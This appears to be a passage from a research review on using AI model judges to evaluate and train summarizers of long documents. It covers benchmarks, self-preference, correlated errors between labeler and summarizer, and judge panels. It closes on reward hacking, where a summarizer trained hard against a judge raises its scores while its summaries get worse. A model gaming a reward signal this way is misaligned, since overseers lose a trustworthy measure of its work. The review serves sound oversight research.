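Reconstruction did better than the direct score on all three tests, and training on the direct score left the model worse at answering questions about past chats than it was with no training. But on questions about facts that had changed over time, the model trained on direct scores did better, reaching 0.71 compared with 0.43 for reconstruction.

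This is a better test of the reward than most summarization studies offer, because it compares the models by their task results rather than by another opinion of the summaries. A model judge still supplies the training signal, but its job is easier because it compares two short passages rather than deciding whether a summary of a long history is good.

The method may transfer poorly to documents that people read. An agent may need almost any detail later, but a reader wants the important points, and the reconstruction reward doesn't measure importance separately. For example, a summary of a medical paper could leave out the one sentence reporting that the main result failed to replicate and lose very little reward, because that sentence is a tiny part of the text.

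## Can a model judge a summary of a source that no rater has read?

A rater who has read a medical paper will notice if a summary leaves out a failed replication that the paper reports. If no rater has read the paper, developers have no reliable human preference to compare with a model judge's. To test a judge on long sources that raters haven't read, researchers need another way to determine which summary is better.

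### Where a trusted answer can come from

For *FABLES* (2024), Kim, Chang and colleagues asked people who had already read a book to check the claims in model-written summaries of it. In *LongSumEval* (2026), Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues cite that study as evidence that automatic measures often fail to detect unfaithful claims about long documents. Using existing readers as raters suits novels, which many people read for pleasure. It is harder with a 300-page audit report, because few people have read any particular one and those who have may have helped write it.

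Researchers can also generate the source documents themselves, using facts they have chosen, so that they know in advance what a good summary should include. Laban and colleagues did this for *Summary of a Haystack* (2024), repeating the chosen facts across sets of documents. A person can check a summary against a list of those facts without opening the documents. But this check skips the hardest part of judging a summary of a real document, which is deciding what matters.

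Questions with known answers are an even simpler test. A dataset supplies a long text, a question and the correct answer, and the judge picks the better of two responses. People would rarely dispute which response is right, but the judge may need only one passage to decide. Judging a summary is different because most of the source is relevant and there is no single correct answer.

Researchers can deliberately make one summary in a pair worse, for example by letting a model read only part of the source before writing it. They then know which summary should be worse, though it may not be in every case.

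### How well judges do on long sources

In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) used known answers and deliberate damage to build Long-RewardBench, which tests model judges on sources of up to 128,000 tokens. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs of responses across seven tasks, including question answering, code and safety. In 200 of these pairs, the responses are summaries that models wrote from full or truncated sources. The summary with the higher ROUGE-L score counts as the better one. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with a reference summary in the same order, even if other words come between them.

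Word overlap with a reference summary is a weak standard, as Stiennon's team found with summaries from their best models. In Long-RewardBench, the winners typically score 40% to 80% higher than the losers, so overlap probably ranks them correctly more often than in Stiennon's comparisons. But a judge still loses a point whenever it picks a good summary that is worded differently from the reference.

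Tang's team also trained four small judge models to handle long sources. The table gives accuracy on the summary pairs alone, where guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.5% | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53.5% | – |
| Gemma-2-27B | 5.0% | – |
| Selene-Mini-8B | 58.0% | 67.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 68.5% |
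| Qwen3-8B | 45.0% | 68.0% |
| Con-J-7B | 43.0% | 65.5% |

A judge guessing at random on 200 pairs would usually score between 43% and 57%. So Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of mid-2025, did hardly better than guessing.

Gemma probably scored 5% because it had stopped giving usable answers. A judge that was still answering would have to know the right answer to avoid it so consistently, and across all tasks Gemma's score fell from 44% on sources of about 4,000 tokens to zero from 16,000 tokens up. Tang and colleagues found that judges given long inputs often ignore the required answer format or the source. Some also write an explanation that supports one response and then choose the other. This contradiction would be especially harmful in training data, because a preference label records only the choice.

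To make reliable training examples without long reading, the team first picked out the passages that mattered for a judgment and had a strong model judge the responses from those alone. They then put the discarded text back around the passages and trained the small judge to reach the same verdict from the full-length source. A second stage of training rewarded explanations that matched the verdict. The method depends on a few passages being enough to decide, which is true of most questions about a document but much less true of a summary of the whole document.

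The first stage alone raised Qwen3-8B's score on summaries from 45.0% to 61.0%. Some of this gain probably comes from learning the answer format, because many of the model's earlier errors may have been unusable answers. The trained judges can still be useful. Con-J-7B chose the better of two responses to each of 4,000 long prompts, and fine-tuning a model on those choices improved its performance on long documents. Fine-tuning on choices by an ordinary judge trained on short texts did not help.

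### Does accuracy fall as the source gets longer?

The answer depends on the model doing the judging and, to an awkward extent, on the test used to evaluate it. These are Tang and colleagues' results for all seven tasks combined.

| Source length | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B, before training | Qwen3-8B, after training | Qwen2.5-72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K tokens | 74.9% | 53.9% | 60.3% | 61.4% | 57.9% |
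| 8K | 59.7% | 48.2% | 51.8% | 57.1% | 49.0% |
| 16K | 44.5% | 34.9% | 55.5% | 59.6% | 57.5% |
| 32K | 32.8% | 23.4% | 53.3% | 64.2% | 56.5% |
| 64K | 45.7% | 44.8% | 64.7% | 69.8% | 64.7% |
| 128K | 36.5% | 25.2% | 87.0% | 80.8% | 80.9% |

Llama's accuracy drops by half, but the last three judges do best on the longest sources. Their better results are more likely due to a change in the mix of tasks than to longer sources being easier to judge. Across the whole benchmark, safety questions make up about a quarter of the shortest items and none of the longest, while question answering rises from 12% to 46%. Gemini scored 37.9% on safety and 65.4% on question answering, so it would appear to improve with length even if length had no effect on it.

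In a separate test limited to question answering and synthetic reasoning problems, the team kept the task fixed and varied the length of the source. On question answering, the best judge was right almost every time when the source was under 1,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, all four judges fell below 50% accuracy. This is better evidence that longer sources make judging less accurate, at least for those judges.

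Newer models do much better. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested 18 judges on 243 pairs from Long-RewardBench, with sources of up to 64,000 tokens. Kev-4B, the smallest judge in the table below, is a "decision model", which returns probabilities for a fixed set of options and writes no text. It refused 27 of the longest items, so the table covers the other 216.

| Judge | 4K (59 pairs) | 8K (59) | 16K (48) | 32K (41) | 64K (9) | All |
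|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 84.7% | 84.7% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 77.8% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 83.1% | 84.7% | 72.9% | 80.5% | 88.9% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 79.7% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 73.2% | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9% | 76.3% | 75.0% | 58.5% | 55.6% | 70.8% |
| Kev-4B | 78.0% | 59.3% | 56.2% | 56.1% | 44.4% | 62.5% |

Subramanian describes GPT-5.6 as staying at about 81% at every length, but its scores without reasoning range from 72.9% to 88.9%. With so few pairs at each length, differences that large could be due to chance. The scores show no steady decline as length increases.

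Kev-4B's fall from 78.0% to 44.4% is weak evidence because the second figure is four right out of nine pairs, a result that a judge with a true accuracy anywhere from about 14% to 79% could plausibly get. The fall to 59.3% at 8,000 tokens is much better evidence that the small model struggles, because it rests on 59 pairs. Subramanian suggests retrieving the relevant passages before giving a long source to a model of this kind.

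A judge's score on short texts is a poor guide to its score on long sources. Opus 5.5 scored 94.7% on JudgeBench, the highest of any judge, on short pairs where one answer is objectively correct. But on the long sources it scored about ten points below GPT-5.6 and no better than some of the cheap decision models. GPT-5.6 and Opus saw each long pair in only one order, so position bias may have affected their scores.

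None of these newer results is specifically about summaries. Subramanian didn't report a separate figure for them, and if summary pairs made up the same share of the sample as of the full benchmark, there were only about 49, too few for a precise figure. GPT-5.6's 81% therefore shows that a strong model can compare responses to long documents fairly well, but not that it can choose the better of two summaries of such a document.

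### Invented claims and missing facts

A model judge, like a human rater, has more trouble finding omissions than false claims. It can check a claim by searching the source for the claim's words, but nothing in the summary points to a missing fact. To find one, the judge has to decide what matters in the source and check whether the summary includes it.

*AbsenceBench* (2025) tests part of this task by giving a model a text and a copy with some pieces deleted, then asking it to list what is missing. This is simpler than judging a summary, because the copy should contain everything in the original. A summary of a 75,000-word report should leave out nearly all of it, so the judge has to find the few omissions that matter among thousands that don't.

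Checking coverage requires reading the whole source, while checking faithfulness requires only the passages that bear on the summary's claims, so the work of a faithfulness check grows mostly with the length of the summary. A judge that loses track of a long source halfway through may still catch an invented name, but it will probably miss that the summary left out something from the second half.

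### LongReward

One response to these difficulties is to break the judgment into parts small enough for a model to handle. Fine-grained scoring does this for short summaries, usually with key facts from a human reference. In *LongReward*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024) scored responses to long sources this way without a reference, then used the scores to train models. Their judge, GLM-4, gave each response four scores from 0 to 10, and the reward was the average.

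Two of the scores, for helpfulness and logical consistency, depend only on the user's request and the response, so the judge doesn't need the source. For faithfulness, the judge splits the response into factual statements, mostly one per sentence. A search system then finds the five passages of 128 tokens that best match each statement. The judge marks the statement 1 if they fully support it, 0.5 if they partly do and 0 if they don't. The score is

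faithfulness = 10 · (1/n) Σ a_i, for i from 1 to n

where n is the number of statements and a_i is the mark for each. A summary with eight statements, of which five have full support, two have partial support and one has none, scores 10 × 6/8 = 7.5.

To measure coverage (completeness in the paper), the judge reads the whole source in chunks of 4,096 tokens and extracts whatever is relevant to the request from each. It then reads the extracts together and scores how much of the important material the response includes. For a 64,000-token source and a summary with 20 statements, the judge reads at most 12,800 tokens of the source to check faithfulness, but all 64,000, in 16 chunks, to check coverage.

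To test whether this works better than asking for a preference directly, Zhang and colleagues rated responses to long-document requests by hand and made 464 pairs.

| Method | Agreement with human preference |
|---|---|
| GLM-4 compares the two responses directly, with the source | 57.1% |
| Reward model that never sees the source | 58.3% |
| LongReward | 66.2% |
| LongReward without the faithfulness score | 57.8% |
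| LongReward without the coverage score | 57.8% |

The direct comparison is essentially the method that Lee's team used on Reddit posts, where it agreed with raters 78% of the time. Here it did no better than a model that had not seen the source. Scoring in parts helped, and most of the improvement came from the two scores that require the source. But the 464 pairs come from a benchmark with only 50 requests, so they are not independent tests. LongReward also agreed with people on only 66.2% of the pairs, which leaves about a third where it disagreed.

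The team then trained two models with DPO, using documents of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. For each request, the model wrote ten responses, and the ones with the highest and lowest rewards became the preference pair. GPT-4o rated the trained models' output out of 100.

| Source of preference pairs | Llama-3.1-8B, summaries | Llama-3.1-8B, questions on several documents | GLM-4-9B, summaries | GLM-4-9B, questions on several documents |
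|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 39.6 | 44.5 | 42.1 | 50.9 |
| Reward model that never sees the source | 42.7 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 57.4 |
| LongReward | 43.2 | 55.8 | 48.5 | 58.8 |

LongReward improved the summaries, but a reward model without access to the sources improved them almost as much, with differences of only 0.5 and 0.3 points. Reading the source clearly helped Llama answer questions, so its small effect on summaries is surprising. Perhaps these summaries mostly needed better writing, which a judge can reward without the source. GPT-4o may also have missed a real difference, because it rated the summaries against reference answers rather than the documents.

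Two of the researchers, who already knew the test material, also compared Llama's responses before and after LongReward training, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's response for 54% of the 50 requests and the original's for 8%, and rated the rest as ties. The trained model also did better on both faithfulness and coverage. This is encouraging, but the researchers judged by the same four standards that the reward used, and not all the requests were for summaries.

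Training also made Llama's responses more detailed. An automatic check found that the number of facts per response rose from about 22 to 33, while the share of supported facts rose slightly, from 91.9% to 92.9%. The average number of unsupported facts per response therefore rose from roughly 1.8 to 2.3, which makes the trained model slightly worse for a reader who needs a summary with no errors, even though its error rate is lower.

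### What LongReward can miss

A judge that is given only retrieved passages can miss a contradiction elsewhere in the source. Suppose a summary says a drug reduced deaths. The search finds the paragraph that reports the reduction, and the judge marks the claim as supported. If an appendix explains that the effect disappeared after the researchers corrected a data error, the judge will miss this unless the search also returns the appendix. Claims about the whole document, such as that a report "never discusses costs", are also a problem because no 128-token passage can establish them.

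Reading in chunks has a different weakness, because the judge must select extracts from each chunk before it has processed the later ones. It may omit a remark that seems minor in chapter 2 but turns out to be crucial in chapter 9. The extracts are themselves a summary that nobody has checked, and the final coverage score can't account for anything they omit.

The method is also expensive, at tens of model calls per response. The extracts depend on the source and the request but not on the response, so a developer could save money by making them once and using them to judge all ten candidates. But any omission in the extracts would then affect every comparison.

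### Judging with questions

LongSumEval turns both checks into questions and answers. For coverage, a model writes 6 to 12 questions about the most important content of the source and then tries to answer them from the summary alone. The score is the share that it can answer. For faithfulness, the model writes 4 to 10 questions and answers from the summary and answers the same questions again from the source. The score is

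faithfulness = (1/n) Σ 1[s_i > 0.6] · s_i, for i from 1 to n

Here s_i is the similarity between the two answers to question i, from 0 to 1, and the bracket is 1 if the similarity is above 0.6 and 0 otherwise. If five pairs of answers have similarities of 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, the last two count as zero and the score is 2.6/5, or 0.52.

A person can read the questions to see why a summary scored badly, which a bare preference label doesn't show. Nguyen and colleagues also give the unanswered questions back to the summarizer so it can revise the summary. This raised coverage on all five of their test sets, although they measured the improvement with the same method. On scientific papers, revising every summary raised the coverage score by 10% and lowered the faithfulness score by 6%.

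The team compared the scores with human judgments using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The highest significant correlations were 0.683 for faithfulness and 0.738 for coverage. The first comes from short news articles and the second from patent abstracts and claims, although the paper describes both as results on long documents. The better of the team's two models had mixed results on longer sources.

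| Source | Faithfulness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| News articles (SummEval) | 0.683 | 0.500 |
| Patent abstracts and claims | 0.800 (not significant) | 0.738 |
| Scientific papers | 0.485 | 0.443 (not significant) |
| Government reports | 0.030 (not significant) | 0.515 |
| Reddit posts | 0.245 | 0.262 |

The faithfulness figures compare answers by their closest exact or partial string match. Other ways of comparing answers raised the figure for government reports to at most 0.273, which is still not significant. On these reports, the coverage score followed human judgment better than the faithfulness score did, which is surprising because omissions ought to be harder to find.

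Even the longest sources, the government reports, may be shorter than the paper states. It gives their average length as about 27,600 words, but it also gives an average of 227 words for the OpenAI team's Reddit summaries, which were supposed to be under 48 tokens. The figures are probably character counts, which would make the average report around 4,500 words, or about 15 pages.

Some of the correlations also seem to measure how well the method ranks whole summarization systems, not individual summaries. The study used 12 systems on the government reports, which makes 66 pairs, and every correlation it gives for these reports is a multiple of 1/66 after rounding. If the correlations do compare systems, a faithfulness correlation of 0.030 means that the method ordered 34 pairs the same way people did and 32 the opposite way. For coverage, the split would be 50 to 16.

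A preference label used in training is a choice between two individual summaries. A method can rank systems well and still be unreliable on a single pair, because averaging over many documents cancels out random errors. The Reddit result is therefore probably more relevant to AI labeling. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.262 means the method chooses the same summary as people about 63% of the time.

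The questions are the other weak point. Three evaluators found that about 92% of the questions were about key information and that 98% could be answered from the source, but that only 60% of the question sets covered everything a summary should include. If no question covers the failed replication, omitting it does not lower the summary's score. The risk grows with the length of the source, since 12 questions about a 75,000-word source is one per 6,250 words. Adding questions does not reliably help. On scientific papers, the correlation for coverage was 0.667 with 3 to 6 questions, 0.394 with 9 to 15 and 0.576 with 12 to 18.

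The coverage score also counts a question as answered whether or not the answer is right. A summary that gives the wrong number of deaths still gets credit for including a number. Only the faithfulness check can catch the error, but it uses at most ten questions, which may not cover that number if the summary is long.

### Summaries of many documents

Summaries that cover several documents give another reason to use a model, because a rater has to read every document and notice where they overlap or disagree. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* used GPT-4.1 instead of people for its final comparisons. It also used a model to supply the training reward, by reducing the sources and the summary to lists of topics.

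For news, Qwen2.5-7B extracts ten short topic phrases from each article and five from the summary. A separate model turns each phrase into a vector, and the similarity of two phrases is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Coverage is the average similarity between each article topic and the closest summary topic. Precision is the same calculation in the other direction, from each summary topic to the closest article topic. The reward for each article is the harmonic mean of the two:

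r = 2 · coverage · precision / (coverage + precision)

If coverage is 0.6 and precision is 0.8, the reward is their harmonic mean, 0.96/1.4, or about 0.69. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower number, so a summary can't make up for missing topics by staying on the topics it includes. The system averages the reward over all the articles, which prevents the summarizer from covering one article well and ignoring the rest.

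This rewards coverage without needing a reference summary or a rater. But topics capture very little of a document's content. "The court upheld the ban" and "the court struck down the ban" could both produce the phrases "court ruling" and "ban", so a summary could reverse the decision and still receive the full reward. The reward also misses disagreements between articles. If one article reports 12 deaths and another reports 40, a summary that gives only one figure still covers the topic in both.

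## Do the labeler and the summarizer make the same mistakes?

When no human rater has read the source, the AI labeler may be the only check on the summarizer during training. How many errors it catches depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose the labeler misses 20% of false claims in tests on other models' summaries. If a new summarizer makes ten false claims, a developer would expect the labeler to miss two. But if the false claims all come from source sentences that both models misread, the labeler will miss all ten.

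The labeler and the summarizer probably make some of the same mistakes. Language models learn from much of the same public text, so they can learn the same misconceptions. Many were also developed from the same earlier model or trained on another model's output. Sometimes one model does both jobs, as in Google's helpful-dialogue experiment, where the labeler and the model being trained started as the same checkpoint.

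Research on this problem covers three effects:

- Self-preference means that a judge rates its own output above equally good output from other sources.
- Family preference means that a judge does the same for related models, such as a smaller model from the same company.
- Correlated errors are failures by two models on the same items, more often than chance would produce. They can occur without any favoritism, because a judge that shares a misconception with the summarizer will approve the resulting mistake whoever wrote it.

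### GPT-4 and its own news summaries

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested self-preference on 1,000 news articles each from XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each summarized the articles, in one sentence for XSum and three or four short lines for CNN/DailyMail. The researchers matched the punctuation and capitalization of these summaries to those of the human-written ones.

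Each model then judged an article's summaries in pairs. It saw the article and two unlabeled summaries, its own and one by another model or a person, and chose the better one. In a separate test of self-recognition, it had to say which summary it had written. The team ran every comparison with the summaries in both orders and averaged the probability that the judge gave to its own summary. A score of 0.5 means no preference in the first test, or no ability to tell the summaries apart in the second.

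| Judge | Prefers own summary, XSum | Prefers own summary, CNN/DailyMail | Recognizes own summary, XSum | Recognizes own summary, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.705 | 0.912 | 0.672 | 0.747 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.582 | 0.431 | 0.535 | 0.481 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.511 | 0.505 | 0.514 | 0.505 |

Only GPT-4 strongly preferred its own summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, it chose its own summary in both presentation orders for 88% of pairs, and the other summary in both orders for 3%. GPT-3.5 slightly preferred summaries from other sources on that dataset. We can learn little about self-preference from Llama 2's scores, because position bias determined most of its choices. On CNN/DailyMail, it reversed its preference on nearly every pair when the order of the summaries changed.

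### Does recognition cause the preference?

A judge could prefer its own summaries because it recognizes them, or because they happen to have qualities it rates highly. To find out, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries and checked whether self-preference rose too. They also fine-tuned the models on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the longer of two summaries. These are GPT-3.5's scores on CNN/DailyMail.

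| What fine-tuning taught GPT-3.5 to choose | Recognizes own summary | Prefers own summary |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Its own summary (500 XSum articles) | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| Its own summary (500 CNN/DailyMail articles) | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| The longer summary (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| The summary with more vowels (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.176 | 0.171 |
| The more readable summary (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.617 | 0.629 |

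The two scores rise and fall together, which the researchers take as evidence that recognition contributes to self-preference. They also checked whether fine-tuning had improved the models' writing, since that would have justified a stronger preference. It had not, as judges gave the fine-tuned models' summaries an average score of 0.46 against the originals'.

But the rows on length and vowels suggest a simpler explanation. The prompts for all these tasks are nearly identical, and each ends by asking for "1" or "2". A model fine-tuned to choose the longer summary may keep choosing it whatever the question, so its answers about authorship and quality would match even if neither affected the other. Llama 2's results were also less consistent. After fine-tuning on CNN/DailyMail, it scored 0.592 at recognizing its own summaries from that dataset but exactly 0.5 on preference for them. The team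 acknowledges that its experiments do not prove the causal claim.

Another experiment changed only the prompt, adding the author's name after each summary. With correct names, GPT-4's preference for its own XSum summaries was 0.73. Swapping the names reduced that preference to 0.32, so GPT-4 now favored the summary labeled as its own. On CNN/DailyMail, the swap lowered the score only from 0.94 to 0.89, so GPT-4's preference there depended on something besides the label, either the quality of its summaries or their style.

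A developer can easily keep authors' names out of the labeling prompt, but hiding their style is harder. The researchers suggest paraphrasing text so that the judge cannot recognize it, but paraphrasing a summary can introduce errors or remove ones the judge is supposed to find.

### Is the judge's own summary simply better?

GPT-4 was the most capable of the three models, so people might have preferred its summaries too. All three judges favored their own summaries most when the alternative was written by a human, and human-written reference summaries are often poor. OpenAI's labelers, for example, preferred the first three sentences of news articles to the reference summaries. Panickssery and colleagues did not collect human judgments of quality, so we can't tell from their scores whether a model favored its own summaries out of bias or because they were better.

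They do offer some indirect evidence of bias. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries a score of 0.70 against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own a score of 0.45 against GPT-4's. If both models were measuring the same quality accurately, the two scores would add up to 1, but here they add up to 1.15. In the experiment, the total was above 1 for every pair of models, so the models in each pair must have disagreed about quality in a way that favored their own summaries. This could still happen without self-recognition, because a model that favors detail will write detailed summaries and also score them higher. Either cause is a problem for a developer who wants labels that reflect raters' preferences.

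Later work controls for quality by using questions with known answers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), 39 models answered 8,707 difficult exam questions in their own words, and nine judges marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key. The models also answered multiple-choice versions of the questions, which the researchers used to measure each model's true accuracy and how similar its answers were to each judge's.

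That measure adjusts for the agreement that two accurate models would reach by chance:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

In the simplest case, c_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two models that are each right 80% of the time should match on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of questions. If they actually match on 80%, κ is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38. The full version also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

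Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions, 51% to 41%. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Judges also gave higher marks to similar models from outside their own family.

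This is better evidence than the news summaries provide, because a difference in accuracy can't easily explain it. But favoritism may not explain it either. A judge without an answer key has to rely on what it knows, so it will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, and that alone would raise the marks of models similar to it.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

Language models often make the same mistakes as each other. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used data from two public leaderboards to study multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the two chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and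 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would mislead people too. Still, a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging can't correct it.

Relatedness between models explains part of the overlap in their mistakes. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, after adjusting for other differences, models from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often, and a shared base architecture added another 7.6 points. On HELM, a shared company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered far more. The regression by Kim's team predicts about 60% agreement between two unrelated models of average accuracy, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation above average.

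Different brand names are also weak evidence that two models differ. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers found no public statement of a connection between them.

Goel and colleagues also found that errors become more alike as models improve. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on two collections of hard questions, after adjusting for chance. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions. A stronger labeler makes fewer mistakes, but its remaining mistakes may therefore be more likely to match those of a strong summarizer.

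Neither study included summaries, and both used models from before mid-2025. A multiple-choice question gives every model the same few wrong answers to choose from, whereas two summarizers can add completely different false details. Omissions may be more like multiple-choice errors, because two models can easily leave out the same information. A developer could test for shared mistakes by collecting false claims and serious omissions from several summarizers, including the one in training. If the labeler approves more of that summarizer's errors than equally serious errors by the others, the labeler's average miss rate understates how often it misses errors by the summarizer in training.

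Kim's team also treated one model's answers as the answer key for the rest, which showed how shared errors distort a judge's scores. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and a weaker model gets 60, and the weaker model misses every question the judge misses. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 20 questions, the judge marks 12 wrong answers correct and gives the weaker model 72 instead of 60. Now suppose a better model gets 90 right, including all 80 that the judge gets right. They both miss ten questions and give the same wrong answer on six, so the judge gives the better model 86 instead of 90.

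Kim and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company, and underrated more accurate ones. If the same happens in training, a summarizer that surpasses its labeler will lose reward wherever it is right and the labeler is wrong.

A labeler can also teach a student less when they make the same mistakes. Goel's team trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from four smaller models that had first learned each task. Across 15 language tasks, the student's accuracy averaged 75.1% before training and the labeler's 79.2%, but the trained student reached 82.5%. Students improved more on tasks where their answers had differed more from the labeler's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. Much of this correlation reflects the labeler's greater accuracy on those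 tasks, and controlling for the accuracy gap weakens it to −0.35. The labels were of correct answers, not preferences between summaries, but a preference labeler should also have less to teach a summarizer that shares its mistakes.

### Judges that grade their own students

Training can make two models more alike. If a model writes the examples that a smaller model learns from, the smaller model picks up its habits, and the larger model may then overrate the smaller model's output when it acts as judge. *Preference Leakage* (2025) names this problem and reports that each judge was clearly biased toward the student models trained on its data. The bias was larger for smaller students and for certain types of question. It was also hard to detect, especially when the question or the quality being judged was subjective. Choosing the better of two accurate summaries is often subjective.

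In RLAIF, the summarizer is supposed to learn the labeler's preferences, so higher scores from the labeler show only that training worked as designed. Evidence of better summaries has to come from another source. For example, when GPT-4o replaced the labeler as the grader of Song and colleagues' summarizer, the measured gain in faithfulness fell by almost half. Leakage could explain part of that drop, but GPT-4o may also just grade differently.

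A new judge from another company reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. It may have learned from the labeler's output too, or it may share the labeler's mistakes for the reasons Kim's team found. The researchers recommend checking each combination of judge and model against known correct answers. For a summarizer, this means having people verify a sample of its summaries.

### What a panel of judges adds

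A developer can also combine the verdicts of several judges, and the benefit depends on whether they miss different things. Suppose each of two judges misses 20% of false claims, and the developer rejects a claim if either judge flags it. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of false claims. If they miss exactly the same claims, the second judge adds nothing and the figure stays at 20%. The general formula is

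share missed by both = m² + ρm(1 − m)

where m is each judge's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent judges to 1 for identical ones. With m at 0.2 and ρ at 0.5, the two judges miss 12% together, so half of the benefit is gone.

Letting either judge reject a claim also rejects more true claims. The table assumes that each judge wrongly flags 10% of these.

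| Rule for flagging a claim | False claims missed, independent judges | False claims missed, identical judges | True claims flagged, independent judges | True claims flagged, identical judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Either of two judges | 4% | 20% | 19% | 10% |
| Majority of three judges | 10.4% | 20% | 2.8% | 10% |

A majority vote of three independent judges improves on one judge only if each judge is right more often than not. On the adversarial pairs that Mukherjee and Sitaram used, where the better-looking answer is the worse one, 72% of the 50 judges did worse than chance. The judges came from 21 model families, so choosing models from different companies would have offered little protection. Three independent judges with the average accuracy of 45.6% would reach the right majority verdict about 43% of the time, slightly less often than one judge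 alone.

Adding more models may not help much either. In a hiring simulation, Kim's team had up to 20 firms each use a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interview the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit, so part of the agreement may be sound judgment, but the 20 models provided far fewer than 20 independent opinions.

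Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of three large models, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, to compare written feedback on short stories. Smaller models from the same families had written much of the feedback. The researchers measured family preference as

Δ = win rate from the judge in the same family − average win rate from the other two judges

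Comparing the judges with one another controls for quality, since all three should favor good feedback. The differences were small. Gemma favored its own family by 3.8 percentage points more than the other judges did, and Llama by 2.6 points more, while Qwen favored its own by 2.8 points less. The effects between Gemma and Llama were slightly larger. Gemma favored Llama's family by 5.1 points less than the other judges did, and Llama favored Gemma's by 4.2 points less.

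This is evidence against favoritism, at least for this task. But Δ can't detect a mistake that all three judges make. If they all overrate long feedback, the win rates rise together and Δ stays at zero.

The panel's majority vote matched human ratings only slightly better than each judge did alone. Five people with writing or editing experience rated 600 pieces of feedback. The correlation between the judges' verdicts and the ratings of overall quality was 0.36 for Llama, 0.35 for Gemma and 0.34 for Qwen, compared with 0.38 for the majority vote. If the judges' departures from the human ratings had been independent, averaging three such judges would have given a correlation of about 0.54. The human ratings were noisy, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31, so the judges may agree partly on real qualities that the ratings did not capture. Even so, the small gain suggests that the three judges'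 verdicts mostly duplicated one another, despite the judges showing little family preference.

Goel and colleagues warn that juries of models could amplify shared biases. A developer choosing a panel should therefore test the candidates on the same set of known errors and count how many they all miss. If two models each miss 20% of the errors but have only about 4% in common, as expected if their misses were independent, the second model is worth paying for. If they have 18% in common, the money would be better spent on a different kind of check, such as searching the source for each claim or having a person read it.

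## What happens when a summarizer is trained hard against a model judge?

Training against a model judge's scores usually improves a summarizer at first, but with heavier training, scores can keep rising while the summaries get worse. This is called overoptimization, or reward hacking, especially when the summarizer has learned a particular trick. It can happen without anyone trying to mislead the judge, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever scores well.

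### Human labels do not prevent it

Stiennon and colleagues found overoptimization with a reward model trained only on human labels. They trained summarizers against an early version of that model, varying the weight of the KL penalty so that some stayed close to the SFT baseline and others moved far from it. Labelers compared the results with the posters' own summaries. Light training improved the summaries, according to the labelers. With heavier training, people's preference for the summaries fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their choices. One summarizer reached a KL divergence of 250, compared with 14 for the team's final model.

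Another test used best-of-n, a method in which a summarizer writes many summaries of each post and the one with the highest score is kept. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when the score came from ROUGE than when it came from the reward models.

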